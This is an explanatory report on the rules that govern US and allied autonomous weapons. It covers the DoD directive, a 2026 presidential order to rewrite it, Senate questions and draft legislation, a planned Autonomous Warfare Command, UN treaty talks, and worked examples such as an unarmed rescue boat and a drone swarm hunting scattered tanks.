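Several weapons do not need the senior review, though they must still meet the rules on testing and human judgement. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend manned bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, or that defend deployed unmanned vehicles. These defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment such as missiles, not people on foot.

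| System | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a truck an operator marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's guns that fire automatically at missiles under crew supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Drone guarding a hidden officer that picks out enemy armoured vehicles by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
| Unarmed boat sent to collect swimmers | Not covered | No |

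The third row limits what a commander can delegate. A commander might want to let a drone fire at one type of armoured vehicle if jamming cuts its link, because only the enemy has that type. But a type of vehicle is not a specific target group, and no exemption applies because the drone would be protecting an officer hiding on a mountain, not a base or a vehicle. The regional commander must use weapons as officials tested and approved them, and so cannot give the drone this permission unless they have approved it for this use, even if the permission would be sensible at the time.

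### Does the directive cover a rescue boat?

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or any other system that isn't a weapon, whether autonomous or not. The original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), also excluded "unarmed, unmanned platforms". In its notes on the 2023 text, the think tank CNAS (2023) gives an unarmed surveillance drone as an example of a system the rules don't cover. Assuming the Corsair that picked up the Apache crew off Oman was unarmed, the rules didn't cover it either.

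The three Corsairs that hit Bandar Abbas a month later were weapons, so the directive probably covered them. The directive also excludes manually guided munitions, so it would not apply if operators steered the Corsairs by hand all the way.

Ordinary command rules still govern the rescue boat. An officer needs authority to launch it and has to follow the doctrine on risk, and the Geneva Convention's duty to search for the shipwrecked applies. But these rules don't specifically require anyone to test the boat's software in darkness or against decoys. The requirement to test tank-hunting drones against an enemy who tries to fool them doesn't cover a boat that selects which warm shapes in the water to report, although an enemy with a captured beacon could easily try to fool it. The International Maritime Organization's new safety code doesn't fill this gap because it excludes warships.

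The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI fill part of this gap. They call for testing each system within its defined uses and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the 2023 revision, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* that the Pentagon's AI guidelines apply to any system using AI, "whether a weapon system or not". A night trial of the boat's person detector would be an obvious way to comply.

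But officials told GAO that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, according to an October report described in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). GAO's survey included projects for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage, which are closely related to the software that looks for a pilot under trees.

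Officers can also think the rules are stricter than they are. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, describes an army colonel developing defences against drones who believed the directive forbade him to use autonomy, although it expressly exempted the uses he had in mind. A rescue unit that made the same mistake might assign an operator to every boat and turn boats back whenever the link failed, leaving swimmers in the water.

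### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. (The memorandum addresses the defense secretary as the Secretary of War. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.)

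The memorandum says little about human judgement. It mentions "appropriate human oversight" only once, in a complaint that America's competitors disregard it. It keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", but in a paragraph about censorship, surveillance and civil liberties. The updated directive must respect the chain of command. This requirement protects an officer's authority over subordinates but does not specify how much that officer may leave to software.

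Another clause in the order requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The order came a few months after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of the company's Claude model in fully autonomous weapons. The clause would stop a rescue boat's manufacturer from secretly raising the threshold at which the boat reports a swimmer, but it wouldn't give the commander the power to lower that threshold.

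The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to what American commanders must do.

### Questions from the Senate

A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with six questions. Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed update would weaken testing and review.

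1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that results from software's targeting advice?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether enemies might use incidents with autonomous weapons to turn allies against hosting American forces?
3. How is it balancing speed against the danger that an enemy will manipulate the weapons into killing friends or civilians?
4. What protects civilians in host countries?
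5. Have allies heard about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and how often?
6. Who is responsible for reducing harm to civilians, and does the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have staff for it?

The first question goes beyond the directive, which covers weapons but not software that only advises people. People suspected that advice from software had contributed to the strike on the school at Minab, and even perfect rules for missiles would not have corrected the database.

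Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he had received none. An unnamed defense official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. Hegseth's January memorandum had urged the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

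The official's account doesn't match the directive, which defines weapons that select and attack targets without further human input and then explains how to get them approved. Horowitz likewise told reporters in 2023 that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, but then a person could be "in the loop" for a drone that has been out of contact for hours. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* found no reports that American forces deploy offensive weapons of this kind, and no Pentagon statement that they do not.

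The Pentagon has apparently revised its targeting doctrine as well. In June the Russian outlet Life, summarising a Bloomberg report on internal documents, wrote that AI would have a more important role in choosing targets. Its headline made the stronger claim that the Pentagon was entrusting the choice to AI. A more important role could also mean that software sorts more of the satellite images, so this second-hand summary is weak evidence that commanders have given up any decision.

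Changes to this doctrine could matter more than changes to the directive, because software can influence a strike long before anyone launches a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. The directive's tests would then apply to programs like Maven. They might also apply to much ordinary office software, and the Pentagon would have to decide where the chain starts.

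### The defence authorisation bill

Congress could put some of these rules into law so that the defence secretary could not change them alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft would also write the existing review process into law.

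The draft is more specific about the machines. They would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and let operators supervise them, step in and take manual control. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its supporters evidently see no conflict between more autonomy and more rules.

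The records would probably help commanders most, because investigators could see what a reviewer saw and commanders could learn from near misses before someone died. Manual control is harder to write into law, because an operator can't take over a drone that lost its link ten seconds before impact. If Congress required manual control at every moment, it would forbid the target locks that seem to have served Ukraine well. If it required only a way to abort before the link fails, the requirement would add less than it seems to.

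The draft assigns the Pentagon's operational test office to check that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

In June the bill had not reached the Senate floor and both houses still had to agree on a text, so none of the new provisions bound commanders. NOTUS noted that the bill doesn't describe what human judgement would involve. Horowitz is relaxed about the rewrite of the directive, but he told NOTUS that Congress could usefully enshrine "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force.

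### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced a new headquarters for unmanned forces on 30 September at a Marine Corps base in Virginia. A four-star general or admiral would lead it. The planning team, Project Agincourt, aims for the command to reach initial operational capability, when it can start doing part of its job, by 1 October 2027.

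*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November gives the team until the end of December to discuss the command's powers with Congress, and until 7 January to send the president a candidate to lead it. The approved mission is to work with the armed services and industry to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces quickly.

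Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". Services such as the Army and Navy recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commands such as CENTCOM direct them in operations. Special Operations Command does some of both, and the directive lists its commander, along with the service secretaries, among those who develop autonomous weapons. The new command could follow that model. Each service will also set up its own component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

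Congress has to approve a new unified combatant command. If it doesn't act, the memo allows the defense secretary to delegate existing powers. The Senate committee's draft bill proposes a similar command for robotics that would be responsible for training, doctrine and operations.

The published plans don't specify who would control the vehicles during a mission. Suppose another helicopter goes down off Oman in 2028, and the nearest boat belongs to the new command. The officer in charge of the rescue can launch it at once if the command has handed its boats over to CENTCOM, but has to ask if the command has kept launch authority. Rescue helicopters in the 1991 Gulf War came under the second arrangement. Even if the new command is good at buying and maintaining boats, it could recreate this problem unless its founders decide in advance who may launch them.

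### British, NATO and Australian wording

America's allies use similar phrases but require slightly different things. The Cove compares them for Australian officers. British policy of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", while a wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles require appropriate judgement and care, with "clear human responsibility". Australia's AI policy of March 2026 requires lawful use, adherence to the country's values and controls proportionate to the risk. Its armed forces have not yet published an operational standard.

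All of these countries accept the basic law of war, which requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain, and take precautions. The policies differ more in the training and records they imply than in the targets they allow.

Even so, the differences could matter within a coalition. An article in The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's software. The commander asks a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?", but there isn't time to work out the answer. The article suggests five questions for legal officers to ask, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. It also suggests a second approver for riskier strikes, though that person would add little without different evidence.

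Allies can agree more easily on a rescue if nobody has to use force. An Australian officer and an American one could send the same unarmed boat under either country's policy, but they might disagree about using an armed drone to guard the survivors.

### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023, a group of government experts received a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* notes that the group had to do so "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the agreement would be binding.

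Support for formal negotiations grew during the group's last year. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) counted over 40 states in favour of negotiating from the draft at the start of the group's March session and over 70 by its end. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

They still disagreed about what human control should mean. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a discussion in which participants used both "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One delegation wanted to prohibit weapons that did not allow for one or the other, as well as weapons that behave unpredictably.

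The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it negatively.

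The outcome therefore gives commanders no new duties for now, and it is unlikely to lead to any for rescue boats because the talks concern lethal weapons.

### Tanks that scatter

An example in Just Security shows how "appropriate judgement" and "meaningful control" could permit different things. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the question is whether the drones should look for them.

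Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten tanks could each drive at five metres per second. In 20 minutes each could travel six kilometres, so the ten could be anywhere within about 113 square kilometres. The software can recognise a tank's model, but it can't tell whether that tank was in the original formation.

If officials have approved the swarm only as a semi-autonomous weapon, the drones should probably not start searching for tanks, because the operator selected those ten tanks and "any tank of this model nearby" is not a specific target group. But suppose the swarm has passed senior review as an autonomous weapon, and the commander checks that no friendly unit has this model and limits the search to the 113 square kilometres and 15 minutes. The directive could permit this, because the commander has made a considered judgement before the launch and the drones will stay within its limits.

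Under a strict reading of "meaningful human control", a person would have to look at each tank before a drone attacks it. With a working video link, one operator can check ten tanks in five minutes, at 30 seconds each. If jamming cuts the link, the drones have to turn back, and the tanks may kill the brigade's own soldiers the next day.

The strict rule would matter most if something had changed since the launch. For example, one crew may have climbed out with their hands up, or friendly fighters may have captured a tank and be driving it home. An operator watching the video might notice such a change, which the commander who approved the search before launch had no way of knowing about.

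"Meaningful human control" doesn't have to mean that a person approves each attack. The two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose for it don't require this. A swarm that reliably recognised surrendering crews might meet them if the commander understood how it worked. The British policy, which combines meaningful control with "context-appropriate" involvement, might also allow such a swarm. The dispute is more about whether a person must see the target at the final step than about which adjective to use.

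### Flexible wording or binding limits?

American diplomats chose a vague standard on purpose. Just Security cites their 2016 statement at the UN that the right level of human judgement depends on the setting. A ship's crew with 17 seconds to stop a missile can't do what a patrol commander can do in a day, and a rule strict enough for the patrol would leave the ship undefended. The technology also changes quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy could be out of date within six months. The UN talks have lasted more than ten years, so a treaty could well contain definitions that no longer fit the weapons.

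A precise rule can also produce only formal compliance. If the law required a human to approve every target, a force could comply by giving a sergeant ten seconds to approve each one at the press of a button.

Those who want binding limits reply that "appropriate" lets the people who use a weapon decide what the rule means. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping waivers and ambiguous terms. A president can also order a new version within three months. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues that states should act now because armies already use such weapons in battle, for example in Ukraine. A binding rule would also help the officer with 90 seconds to decide, who could learn it beforehand instead of guessing what an inquiry will later consider appropriate.

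A treaty would do little to stop Russian Shahed attacks on Kyiv if Russia refused to join. It could still bind the states that joined and would settle which standard applies when they fight together. But a state that expects to fight Russia reasonably fears accepting limits that only its own commanders will obey.

Fixed rules and flexible standards suit different matters. Keeping records, reporting near misses and testing in realistic conditions take no time away from a crew under attack, so there is little reason to leave them to discretion. The committee's bill similarly bans outright letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but sets a flexible standard for most other uses.

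Another possible rule would ban letting software choose individual people as targets. The directive's defensive exemptions already cover only equipment, so ships could still shoot at missiles. But the ban would not have saved the British Tornado crew in 2003, because the Patriot's software classified their jet as a missile. It might also lead to the capture of an officer hiding from a foot patrol, because the drone guarding him could not target the patrol's soldiers on its own, even though it could defend itself against a missile.
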